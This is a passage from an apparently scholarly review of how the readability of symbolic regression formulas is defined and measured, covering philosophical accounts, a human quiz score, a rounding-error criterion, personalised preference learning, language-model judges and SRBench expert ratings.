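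Linear models and decision trees both do well on this test, for different reasons. In a linear model, a change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who tries the change at one point knows what it does at every other. A reader understands a decision tree by seeing how it divides up the cases. If a tree predicts a rent of 600 for flats under 50 square metres and 900 for larger ones, going from 40 to 45 square metres leaves the prediction unchanged and doesn't reveal the jump at 50.

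The function a tree computes need not be linear, smooth, continuous or monotonic, so none of these properties can define interpretability. The only functions both families share are constants. Räz calls constants maximally interpretable. By that standard, the formulas in Brotto Rebuli and colleagues' experiment that predicted the same noise for every aircraft wing would be maximally interpretable.

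Räz then considers two more flexible models. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of curves, one for each input, which a reader can plot and examine separately. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) add up products of straight lines that each bend once, and a reader can regroup the terms to see which inputs act alone and which act in pairs. MARS allows interactions, which GAMs do not, but its pieces are simpler than the curves a GAM allows, so neither model is clearly easier to understand.

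Räz concludes from these cases that four things make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves in single variables, and more complicated interactions between variables. These trade off against one another, so they don't combine into a single score. A small decision tree, for example, can contain interactions between many variables and still be easy to read, because each interaction is only a series of yes-or-no questions.

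These four dimensions describe the hard examples better than a node count does. The nested sine has one input and no interactions, so only the shape of its curve makes it difficult. The long sum is difficult only because it is long and has many inputs. Ten years of the logistic map give a polynomial of degree 1,024 in the starting population. But x₁₇/x₄ rates as simple on nearly every dimension, because Räz sets aside what the variables stand for.

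Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is several things, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check each proof; similarly, one can state exactly what makes a linear model or a tree easy to grasp. A sequel, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024), proposes sorting the kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning needs explaining and which part explains it.

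The comparison with proofs is weak because identifying a model's mathematical properties does not establish that people grasp it, in the way that checking a proof establishes its validity. Räz says that grasping should be something people can teach and verify, but his four cases rest on those properties and on the judgement of textbook writers. Tests of readers do exist, such as the quiz about formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020).

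### Understanding the formula and understanding the phenomenon

The quadratic for the cooling coffee meets all four definitions. A reader can write it down, calculate with it, explain its constants as a starting temperature, an initial rate of cooling and a slowing of that rate, and see that it must eventually turn upwards. That reader understands the formula but would still be badly wrong about the coffee, which does not warm up again as the formula predicts.

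Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the reverse is also possible, and that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model whose workings they don't fully know. The argument begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though being in the minority isn't enough to make a counter move.

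Nobody can predict where a particular counter will end up, and different computer versions of the model run differently, but Sullivan holds that neither fact limits what the model can explain. At first, the model lacked evidence that real people move for the reasons it assumes. Until researchers collected some, it showed only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

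Sullivan then compares three neural networks. One recognises skin cancer in photographs, and doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered, and routine check-ups include the test for diabetes. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91 per cent of the time, but it drew partly on grooming and poses, which don't explain the origins of orientation. The networks are about equally opaque but differ greatly in how much they help anyone understand, so Sullivan concludes that the link accounts for the difference.

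Räz, among others, has challenged this conclusion. The comparison shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases. The analogy with Schelling is also loose, since Schelling chose the rule and could state it in a sentence, while nobody can state what a trained network computes. And researchers have to learn something about how a network works to find out whether it relies on a real cause or a misleading clue, so reducing link uncertainty may require a less opaque model.

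In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) questions the notion differently, by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them. Kepler's law was such a model until Newton derived it from gravity. For decades, astronomers could use it and see its consequences without knowing why it held.

Philosophers also disagree about how much truth understanding requires. De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, notes that scientists often gain understanding from unrealistic or even fictional models, and treats intelligibility as the essential condition. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, holds that to understand why something happens, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct or fits the central facts, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw inferences from it. Neural networks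 usually do not meet these conditions because scientists do not know whether the networks contain an explanation, though scientists can still use them to look for one.

A readable formula helps with the last of Beisbart's conditions, because its reader can draw inferences from it, but it does not by itself meet the others. Xie and colleagues' formula for battery life has a bend where the voltage shift reaches 0.0411, and a reader can understand the formula completely without learning why batteries fail. But the reader can see the bend and ask whether something changes inside the cell at that point or whether the bend is an accident of the cells in the training data. A neural network could contain the same bend without anyone noticing. With either model, only experiments on batteries can show which explanation is right.

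## Measuring readability from people's answers

Simulatability and decomposability concern what people can do with a formula, so researchers can measure them by asking people questions. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues did this with an online quiz and used the answers to build a readability score that a program can calculate for any formula. A more recent measure, the Effective Information Criterion, is instead derived from how rounding errors grow during a calculation. Its developers compared it with people's preferences only afterwards.

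### The quiz

The quiz used 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables. A program built them from whole numbers, multiples of π, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Virgolin and colleagues removed constant formulas and ones whose output became enormous.

Half of the questions tested simulatability. One asks for the value of

(5·x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and offers −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. For formulas with one variable, some questions asked people to pick the right graph instead.

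The other half of the questions tested decomposability by having people say how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One question used 5·√sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. When x is positive, the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the correct choice is "bounded but not always defined".

Because the variables don't stand for anything, these questions are closer to de Regt and Dieks's criterion than to Lipton's decomposability. They test whether a reader can see a formula's consequences, but they also test knowledge of trigonometry.

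Virgolin and colleagues emailed students and staff at their own institutes and posted the quiz on Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days, 334 people responded. Each answered four questions of each kind, which gave 2,672 answers, and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4.

### From 2,672 answers to one score

There were so many formulas that most questions had only a few answers. Virgolin and colleagues therefore described each formula by four numbers: its size in nodes, its number of operations, how many of those are non-arithmetic (such as sines), and how many non-arithmetic operations act directly on the result of another. They pooled the answers about formulas with the same four numbers and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points.

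Each group's readability is its share of correct answers multiplied by its average confidence, with confidence rescaled to 0–1. If 70 per cent of the answers are correct and the average confidence is 3 out of 4, which rescales to 0.67, the group scores 47 out of 100. Because confidence is averaged over all answers before the multiplication, confidence in a wrong answer raises the group's readability as much as confidence in a right one.

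A linear model fitted to the 73 points gave this score:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations − 3.4·non-arithmetic operations − 4.5·nested non-arithmetic operations

Adding a variable to a formula lowers its readability score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Putting a sine around a variable lowers the score by 4.1 points, and putting it around another non-arithmetic function lowers the score by 8.6.

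The table applies the score to formulas from earlier sections, with f, g and h standing for any non-arithmetic functions.

| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁₇/x₄ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| a·√a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| f(x) + h(x)·g(x) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| f(g(h(x))) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| the 30-term sum | 119 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 25.8 |

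The formula f(x) + h(x)·g(x) is twice as long as f(g(h(x))) but scores 7.2 points higher for readability, entirely because its functions aren't nested. In f(g(h(x))), g acts on the result of h and f acts on the result of g, and these two nestings lower its score by 9 points.

Since only direct nesting counts, a longer formula can score higher. The plus sign in sin(√x + 1) separates the two functions, so that formula scores 69.8, compared with 66.2 for sin(√x), although few readers would find it easier.

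The score explains roughly half of the variation between groups left out of the fitting (R² of about 0.55). Its average error is 26 per cent, which is more than the 7-point gap between the two formulas with f, g and h, so that gap is weak evidence about any particular pair, though a reasonable guess about formulas of these two kinds in general. The figure for the 30-term sum is even less reliable, because the largest tree the quiz could contain has 31 nodes and a sum of 30 similar terms is much easier to understand than a random formula of the same length.

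The coefficients for size and operations are also hard to interpret, because longer formulas nearly always contain more operations. This makes the two effects hard to separate, so the coefficients don't show that an operation is two and a half times as hard to read as a node.

A more important limitation is that the quiz's formulas had no real-world meaning, so respondents could not use knowledge of physics or medicine to make sense of them. Kepler's law gets the same score, 73.9, for an astronomer as for someone who has never heard of orbits. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with mathematics, and Virgolin and colleagues had too few respondents to fit separate scores by expertise. Later work has tried to learn a personal score for each user instead.

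### Searching with the score

The score was meant to replace node count as the second objective in a search. Virgolin and colleagues compared the two on 13 datasets, five artificial and eight real, using the same genetic program and 50 runs for each. They then compared formulas at the same relative position on each front, for example 5 per cent of the way from the most accurate end.

At that position, the search with the readability score had a significantly lower training error on 12 of the 13 datasets and a significantly lower test error on nine, but its formulas were usually longer. The results for aircraft wing noise show how much the extra length matters. Errors are shares of the variance, and all figures are medians.

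| Second objective | Position on the front | Node count | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability score | 5% from the accurate end | 13 | 0.519 |
| Readability score | middle | 5 | 0.586 |
| Node count | 5% from the accurate end | 5 | 0.586 |
| Node count | middle | 3 | 0.624 |

Both searches found five-node formulas with the same error. The search with the readability score did better because it also kept longer formulas, while the other search had almost nothing beyond five nodes. Virgolin and colleagues similarly suggest that their score keeps the population more diverse because it depends on four numbers instead of one, which lets more formulas survive side by side. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that very short formulas take over when a search minimises size. The accuracy gain is therefore no evidence that the score measures readability well, since a different objective that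 kept the population diverse might have produced it too.

The score changed what the formulas looked like. On six of the eight real datasets, the median size and score in the middle of the front match those of a formula that uses only arithmetic, such as x₁·x₂ + x₃. The search could also use sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, but a penalty of at least four points each usually excluded them. This helps if the true relationship is a ratio or a product, but makes a wave harder to fit.

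Virgolin and colleagues inspected formulas from three datasets and judged those found with the score to be at least as easy to interpret as the others. They did not give the new formulas to the quiz participants or anyone else. The study therefore shows that a program can optimise a score based on human answers, but it does not show that people answer more questions correctly about the formulas it finds.

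### Digits lost to rounding

The Effective Information Criterion (EIC) measures how many significant digits a formula loses when a computer rounds every intermediate result. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, point out that scientists checked many fundamental laws with slide rules, which give only three or four digits. Those scientists could not have used a formula that needs ten-digit arithmetic, and Yu and colleagues regard such a formula as an implausible law and a poor explanation.

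Subtracting two nearly equal numbers is the classic way to lose digits. The formula 10,000·x − 9,999·x equals x. If x is 1.2345 and a calculator keeps five digits, the first product is 12,345 and the second is 12,343.7655, which the calculator rounds to 12,344. The difference is 1 instead of 1.2345, so only the first digit survives. Rounding changed the second product by just 0.002 per cent, but the subtraction cancelled most of both products and left the whole rounding error in the result.

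To calculate EIC, a program works up the expression tree from the leaves. At each node it finds s, the factor by which the accumulated error exceeds a single rounding error:

s² = 1 + Σ κᵢ²·sᵢ²

The 1 stands for the rounding error this node adds. The sum covers the node's branches, and κᵢ is the percentage by which the node's output changes when branch i changes by 1 per cent. Every leaf has s = 1. At each node, the program averages s² over the data, takes the square root and then the base-10 logarithm. EIC is the largest of these values.

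In the example, each product has κ = 1 for both of its branches, so s² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For the subtraction, the two values of κ are 10,000 and −9,999, which gives

s² = 1 + 3·10,000² + 3·9,999² ≈ 600,000,000

so s is about 24,500 and EIC is 4.4. This matches the loss of about four digits on the calculator.

EIC uses the worst node because a later operation can hide an earlier loss of precision. For x near 100, calculating eˣ magnifies a relative error in x a hundredfold, and taking the logarithm shrinks it again. The expression ln(eˣ) therefore gives an accurate result but still has an EIC of about 2, while x has an EIC of 0.

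The 2025 version has a mistake in its derivation, which subtracts two terms that each contain ½·log₁₀ of an error variance. The result should be ½·log₁₀(δ²/σ²), or log₁₀(δ/σ), where δ and σ are the standard deviations of the accumulated error and of a single rounding error. The final line omits the ½, which doubles the number of digits lost and would give 8.8 for the subtraction above. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the correct formula in a revised version with the same title. The mistake cannot affect which of two formulas loses more digits. However, nearly all the EIC values in the results tables are identical in the two versions, so either the program already used the correct formula or the published values are twice as large as they should be.

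Subject to that caution, EIC and length measure different things. The true formulas for 133 problems, mostly from physics, have an average EIC of 0.85. PySR's formulas for these problems are short, averaging nine nodes, but have an EIC of about 2. AI Feynman's formulas average 113 nodes but have an average EIC of only 1.2.

EIC also detects near-cancellation between terms, which is a danger for readers. In the artificial reaction law from LLM-SRBench, −0.2·A² + 0.2·A²/(1 + 0.75·A⁴), the two terms almost cancel when A is small. At A = 0.3, a 1 per cent error in either term changes the result by about 166 per cent, so slightly wrong constants can reverse the direction of the reaction. A node count does not detect this sensitivity. Yu and colleagues calculated an average EIC of 2.8 for the invented equations in that benchmark.

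But the measure also penalises formulas that are easy to read, such as x − 1. Relative error becomes infinite wherever a formula's result passes through zero, as this one does at x = 1. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average of s² is infinite. A program gets a finite EIC only because its data points narrowly miss x = 1, and the result depends on how many points there are. With 200 evenly spaced points, x − 1 has an EIC of 1.5, and with 20,000 it has an EIC of 2.5, which is worse than the average for PySR's formulas.

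EIC and the quiz score can therefore rank formulas differently. On the quiz score, eˣ + √x·sin x beats e^(sin √x) by 7.2 points. For x between 1 and 3, the nested formula has the better EIC (0.16 against 0.71), mainly because sin x gets close to zero as x approaches 3. A sine inside another function can be numerically stable but hard for a person to follow.

Yu and colleagues also added a small penalty for EIC to two search programs, a genetic program and a tree search. On the problems with known formulas, the share solved with an R² above 0.99 rose from 72 to 73 per cent for the genetic program and from 69 to 71 per cent for the tree search. On 122 real datasets, the average R² fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for the genetic program and rose from 0.60 to 0.62 for the tree search. All these changes are within the margins of error. The formulas did become more stable, as expected when a search rewards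 stability.

### What the volunteers preferred

To find out whether people consider stable formulas more interpretable, Yu and colleagues compiled 172 pairs of formulas for 19 real datasets with one or two inputs. The two formulas in a pair differed by at most 0.02 in R² and two nodes in size, but had very different EIC values. In one pair shown in the paper, both formulas have 20 nodes and an R² of 0.98, but one contains the sine of a sine of a cotangent, while the other is a sum of simpler terms.

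The 108 volunteers each judged ten pairs. For each pair, they saw a plot and a description of the data, the two formulas, and the formulas' R² and sizes, but not their EIC values. They then chose the formula they found more interpretable. Yu and colleagues discarded responses that took less than a minute, which left 840 of the 1,080 judgements, or about five per pair. The main text of the 2026 version gives 870, but its appendix gives 840. About 70 per cent of the judgements favoured the formula with the lower EIC.

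A preference this strong is very unlikely to be chance, but it comes from extreme cases. The pairs were chosen to have the largest possible differences in EIC. In the 2026 version, every pair differs by at least two digits, meaning that one formula magnifies errors at least a hundred times more than the other. The difference between e^(sin √x) and eˣ + √x·sin x is only about half a digit, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of these formulas people would prefer.

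The volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. Yu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With an overall 70–30 split, this means two people judging the same pair made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent by chance. If every pair had split 70–30, kappa would have been close to 0. So on some pairs nearly everyone must have preferred the stable formula, while on others opinion was divided or went the other way.

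It is also unclear what the volunteers were responding to. In the 2025 version, every pair contains one formula from PySR and one from the tree search with the EIC penalty. Besides treating rounding errors differently from PySR, the tree search splits each formula into a sum of terms and fits their coefficients by linear regression, so it may produce more sums. Volunteers who prefer sums would then choose its formulas even if stability made no difference to them. The 2026 version describes a pool of formulas from many search programs and a lower threshold for the difference in EIC. Yet it reports the same numbers of pairs, volunteers and retained judgements, and the same average of 4.9 judgements per pair. One of its charts still labels the alternatives as the tree search with and without EIC.

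Even a clean comparison of this kind would measure preference, not understanding. A volunteer could choose the tidier formula and still be unable to say what happens when x doubles. The 2020 quiz was a better test of understanding because its questions had right answers, but it used random formulas that didn't describe anything. The volunteers saw formulas that real searches had found, along with the data they described. Neither study asked people questions with right answers about formulas they might want to use.

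Yu and colleagues call the volunteers "human experts", but they required a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, not knowledge of each dataset's subject. *SRBench++*, a benchmark that includes interpretation by subject experts, notes that size is only one of many factors such experts use to judge a model. They may also check whether a formula has the right units, behaves sensibly in extreme cases or fits an accepted theory. A volunteer with a degree in another field can seldom check these things and has to rely more on how the formula looks.

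### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Yu and colleagues gave their 172 pairs to two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, and told them to act as experts in the field. The models received much the same information as the volunteers, but with sample data points instead of plots, and judged each pair five times. They chose the formula with the lower EIC 72 per cent of the time.

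Yu and colleagues take this as support for the human results, but similar totals do not mean that the models and the people chose the same formula in each pair. If the models had favoured the stable formula in 72 per cent of cases and the volunteers in 70 per cent, each choosing independently, they would still have agreed 59 per cent of the time. A pair-by-pair comparison would show whether they agreed more often than that, but neither version reports one.

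*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored formulas for readability and other qualities. They did not know which program had produced a formula or how the other models had scored it, and each saw the formulas in a different order. The readability question was whether a reader who knows the field could restate the formula in one sentence. The models also recognised fluent formulas that got the biochemistry wrong, although the paper cautions that they cannot replace laboratory expertise.

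The models scored each formula together with a plain-language explanation, so a clear explanation could raise the score of a formula that few people could read unaided. The explanation may also be wrong. *Evolving Explanations* warns that language models often give fluent explanations that are not faithful to the mathematics, especially when terms are nonlinear or interact.

A language model is an odd substitute for a reader who struggles to keep track of a calculation. A language model trained on millions of equations may immediately restate a nested exponential that a doctor or a loan officer could not follow. Developers could check the language model's ratings against quiz results from the people who will use the formulas, but agreement with mathematically trained volunteers would be little evidence that the ratings are accurate for anyone else.

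In *InsightSR*, a language model also guides the search. After each round of evolution, it assesses the formulas on the Pareto front for accuracy, physical interpretability and use of the relevant variables. These assessments influence the next round's starting formulas and how heavily PySR penalises each operation. They can bring in scientific knowledge that a node count lacks. But the search selects formulas partly because the model rates them highly, so a high rating from the same model at the end is not independent evidence that people can read them.

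## How far readers disagree

Yu and colleagues' volunteers often disagreed about which of two formulas was easier to interpret. Understandability depends on the reader, as researchers commonly say, and readers can differ in their mathematical training, their knowledge of the subject and what they want the formula for. Experiments have measured differences in mathematical training much better than the other two.

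### Training, knowledge and purpose

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, report this formula, which a search produced for house prices in Boston:

(x₁₂/x₁₂)·(x₁₂ + x₁₂ − x₅)

A reader who is used to algebra cancels the fraction and sees 2·x₁₂ − x₅, while other readers must work through nine symbols. Teaching can narrow this gap, and so can software that simplifies formulas before anyone sees them.

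Knowledge of the subject matters even when the mathematics is trivial. Another formula from the same experiment is x₁₀ − x₁₁. In the dataset's usual column order, x₁₀ is the number of pupils per teacher, and x₁₁ is a figure based on the share of Black residents. Only a reader who knows this will think to ask whether a valuation should depend on x₁₁ at all.

Such knowledge can also make a longer formula preferable. SRBench, a project that compares symbolic regression programs, gives a medical example in the judging rules for its 2022 competition. An expert may prefer a formula that contains the body mass index (weight divided by height squared) to a shorter one that contains atan(log(√age)/height).

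Readers with the same training and knowledge can disagree about a model because they have different purposes, and one person may have several. The 30-term sum for house prices suits an owner who wants to know how much an extension would add to the price, but an estate agent who values houses by hand would be better off with five terms. An inspector looking for discrimination can skip the arithmetic but has to know what all 30 inputs mean.

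### Learning one reader's preferences

Virgolin and colleagues built a system, ML-PIE, that learns during the search what a particular user finds readable. The user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one, without being given a definition of "interpretable". A neural network learns from the clicks to score any formula for that user, and a genetic program uses the score as an objective alongside error.

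The network receives six numbers about each formula. Four are much like those in the 2020 quiz score, and the other two are the number of constants and the number of different variables.

After each click, the program adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = l · (score of the first formula − score of the second)

Here l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if the user chose the second. If the network scores the first formula 0.2 and the second 0.5, but the user chooses the first, the loss is −1 · (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. The program reduces this loss by raising the first score and lowering the second. The scores have no meaning on their own, but the search uses them mainly to rank formulas.

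To avoid wasting the user's clicks, ML-PIE collects feedback on the formulas whose scores are least certain. It scores each formula ten times, randomly switching off about a quarter of the network's units each time. The average of the ten results is the formula's score, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty.

ML-PIE first trains every network briefly on 100 random formulas labelled with the 2020 quiz score, because a new network would give nearly random scores and some users rarely answer. The search doesn't wait for the user, so someone who never clicks still gets a set of formulas.

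The 61 users were engineering students in Trieste and Gothenburg. They completed 49 runs on the Boston house prices dataset and 45 on a German credit approval dataset, of about ten minutes each. In about half the runs, the student gave at least 100 answers, or at least one every six seconds. That is too fast to work out many predictions, so the answers are first impressions. The screen also showed the size of each formula, which may have encouraged students to choose the shorter one.

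### How similar the students' rankings were

To compare the students, Virgolin and colleagues had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas collected from all the runs. They measured the distance between two rankings with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each formula moves from one list to the other. For an even number r of formulas,

distance = (3/r²) · Σ |position in one list − position in the other|

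Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated ones have an average distance of 1, and reversed ones have a distance of 1.5. If two people rank four formulas in opposite orders, the formulas' positions differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, which total 8, so the distance is 3/16 · 8 = 1.5.

| Rankings compared | Average distance | Average move in a list of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.13 | 390 places |
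| A student and the 2020 quiz score | 0.20 | 600 places |
| A student and formula size | 0.25 | 750 places |
| Two unrelated rankings | 1 | 3,000 places |

On average, the students' networks ranked formulas very similarly. But some pairs of networks disagreed far more than average, especially on the credit data.

These distances are between networks, which may be more or less alike than the students themselves. All the networks started from the same quiz score, so they would have agreed somewhat even if nobody had clicked. They also received only six numbers per formula. If one student found logarithms harder than cubes and another found cubes harder, the networks could not have represented the difference, because both operations count only as non-arithmetic. Conversely, careless or infrequent clicking could make two networks differ even though the students agreed. Asking students about the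 same pair twice would have shown how much of the tail came from inconsistent answers.

The clicks probably contributed to the agreement. The students' rankings were closer to one another than to the quiz score the networks started from, which suggests that the answers shifted the networks in a similar direction. But the brief initial training might also have shifted them all in the same way, and a comparison with networks that had received no clicks would have settled this.

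The experiment also left out most of what could make readers disagree. The students had similar mathematical training and all did the same task. They did not know what the variables stood for, so they could not object to a variable such as x₁₁ because of its meaning. The average distance of 0.13 therefore describes engineering students' first impressions of unexplained symbols. A doctor and a statistician looking at a formula about patients could easily disagree more.

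Each run ended with a blind test. The students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that had minimised size or used the quiz score. For simple formulas, from the middle of the front, it made little difference which search had produced them. For somewhat more complex ones, ML-PIE had these leads:

| Rival objective | House prices | Credit approval |
|---|---|---|
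| 2020 quiz score | almost 15% | 10% |
| Formula size | 20% | −7% |

In the credit data, formulas from the search that minimised size beat the personalised ones. Virgolin and colleagues explain that simple sums predict credit approval quite well, so the search seldom needed anything more complicated. A typical result was x₄ − x₀ − x₀. Among such formulas, the shorter one is nearly always easier to read, so a personal score adds little.

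The leads are also small given the number of students. If each of the 49 house-price runs supplied one comparison, a 20-point lead would mean about 29 choices against 20. Tossing a coin 49 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Virgolin and colleagues call the preference "only marginal" and expect it to grow if the users know the subject and the network takes account of which variables appear.

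### A follow-up with the opposite result

In 2024, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested a version of ML-PIE that could in principle also handle decision trees and other kinds of model (*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*). Its network receives counts of each operation, each variable and the constants, plus three numbers about the shape of the tree. For the Boston data, it receives 24 numbers instead of six.

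The first experiments used simulated users, programs that answer by a fixed rule such as always choosing the shorter formula. The accuracy of the resulting formulas on test data differed significantly between rules in seven of ten comparisons, so it matters whose preferences guide the search. The timing of the answers mattered much less. Simulated users that sped up or slowed down got results about as good as those that answered at a steady pace.

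Forty-two students of engineering, computer science and AI in Trieste then used the system on the Boston data and on a dataset about heating buildings. After each run, they judged four pairs of formulas without knowing which came from their own run, and could call a pair equally interpretable. On average, they preferred the formulas from searches that had used plain size or the quiz score instead of their input.

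Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the students gave too few answers, about 50 per run compared with about 100 in the earlier study. Their simulations support this, because networks given fewer than 50 answers typically ranked formulas poorly. The networks also often failed to predict the real students' next choice, which was rare in 2021. Students who gave many answers tended to prefer the personalised formulas. But students decided how many answers to give, and those who gave more may have differed in other ways, such as having more definite preferences.

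Besides the number of answers, Nadizar and colleagues mention the larger set of inputs, which takes more answers to learn from. (They say the 2021 network used four features, but the 2021 paper lists six.) The new inputs also contain very little information about nesting. For example, ln(ln x₁) + x₂ and ln x₁ + ln x₂ have the same counts and differ in only one of the 24 numbers, the ratio of the tree's depth to its size. Yet direct nesting had the largest penalty in the quiz score. With this encoding, even 100 answers might not have been enough to match the 2021 result.

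Another possibility is that personalisation had little to offer these students. If they mostly agreed about readability, as the 2021 rankings suggest, a general score would already capture most of what they cared about, and a network trained on 50 clicks might add more noise than information. This would also explain the modest gains in 2021. More answers would reduce the noise, but the benefit would stay small if the readers hardly differed. One test would be to show students formulas made for someone else, which neither study did. If the students liked these as much as their own, the personal part of the score would be contributing nothing.

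Some systems let users say what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. In *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), experts edit formulas during the search when the predicted curve misses the data. *rEGGression* (2025) lets users explore a large collection of formulas after the search and filter them by size, number of constants or a pattern. A doctor could ask for every formula that contains weight divided by height squared. This is much quicker than 100 clicks, but it works only for readers who can describe what they are looking for.

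### An epidemiologist judges the formulas

In SRBench's 2022 competition, an expert judged formulas about a subject she knew. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Programs first had to predict better than linear regression on a set of public datasets, and nine went on to the main competition.

Half of the competition used artificial data to test whether programs could recover exact formulas, ignore irrelevant variables, avoid noisy shortcuts, extrapolate and cope with noise. QLattice came first, followed by PySR and uDSR, although the differences among the top five were not statistically significant.

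The other half used daily figures on COVID-19 in New York State from August 2020 to April 2022. The programs had to predict cases, hospitalisations and deaths from earlier counts, vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" for each formula, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The final score combined trust with accuracy and simplicity.

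| Program | COVID-19 score | COVID-19 place | Place on artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 5.75 | 1 | 3 |
| QLattice | 5.21 | 2 | 1 |
| GeneticEngine | 4.99 | 3 | 7 |
| Operon | 4.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Bingo | 4.66 | 5 | 5 |
| PySR | 4.17 | 6 | 2 |
| PS-Tree | 3.15 | 7 | 9 |
| E2ET | 2.72 | 8 | 6 |

According to de Franca and colleagues, several programs predicted well, but uDSR did so with a fairly simple and plausible formula. It was a linear model with one interaction, meaning a weighted sum in which one of the terms combines two variables. Someone who knows the epidemic can check whether each term's sign and size make sense.

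The published ranking does not give the trust ratings separately, so it does not show which program's formulas Majumder trusted most. The rules had said that the expert's ranking would decide the winner, but the organisers instead used the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. Since the winning score is above 5, the top of the trust scale, they must have averaged the programs' ranks on the three criteria, as they did for the artificial data. If 8 is the best rank, a program ranked 8 for both accuracy and simplicity but 4 for trust would score 6.0 and beat uDSR.

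The ratings were also not independent of the other two criteria, accuracy and simplicity. The screen displayed each formula's scores on both, along with graphs of its predictions and the name of the program. If Majumder rated a formula highly because it was accurate, accuracy counted twice. The formulas may also have looked more accurate than they were. Of ten formulas, the organisers showed the one that was most accurate on the test data, although the rules called for the one with median accuracy. They also alternated five weeks of training data with three weeks of test data, so most test periods fell between weeks used for training. Predicting those periods is easier than forecasting a new wave.

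The most serious weakness is that only one person, who was also an organiser, rated the formulas. Another epidemiologist might have ranked them differently, and we can't tell from a single set of ratings. Trust is also different from understanding. A reader may trust a formula they don't understand because its predictions follow the curve, or distrust a formula because they understand it perfectly.

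De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that rating the formulas was hard even for an expert, who first had to decide what counted as interpretable. Comparing formulas in pairs might have given more consistent judgements, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Eight programs predicting three quantities produce 24 formulas to rate but 84 pairs to compare.

*SRBench++*, the later journal version, turned the competition into a benchmark that other researchers can rerun on their own programs. Kahlmeyer and colleagues credit it with introducing expert ratings of interpretability. The entries and scores are unchanged, but the description of the COVID-19 task is different. The 2023 version describes predicting the next day from the previous two days, while *SRBench++* describes predicting two weeks ahead from the previous two weeks and says that the organisers chose these periods after discussing with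 the expert what would be useful. SRBench's results page also mentions 14-day forecasts, so the earlier description was probably wrong.

*SRBench++* also warns that expert ratings reflect judgments made at one time. Someone who writes a new program later can measure its accuracy and formula size in the same way, but can't get a comparable trust rating unless the same expert judges it by the same standards. The paper recommends looking for formulas that fit well with few constants, and suggests description length as one way to measure this. It adds that an expert still has to work out what the result means.

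The second competition, in 2023, went further in that direction. According to Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition*, teams in the interpretability track submitted a formula and a written analysis of it, and a jury scored both. A large formula with a very good interpretation could beat a small one with a weaker interpretation. The winning method, SR-Forest, had come sixth of ten in the separate track for accuracy and simplicity. Only four teams entered the interpretability track, and the jury's scores partly measured how well the teams wrote.

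### Is readability arbitrary?

Simulatability depends on the reader, but it isn't arbitrary. Once the reader, the formula and the time allowed are fixed, a test can show whether the reader works out the formula's output correctly. Similarly, a short test can show whether a particular person can read a Portuguese newspaper.

Preferences are less clear-cut because there is no right answer to compare them with, but they are far from random. The students' rankings were much closer to one another than unrelated rankings would be, even after allowing for the networks' common starting point. Yu and colleagues' volunteers also agreed more often than chance would predict. This much agreement justifies using a general readability score as a default for readers like these, especially when the formulas are short and use only arithmetic.

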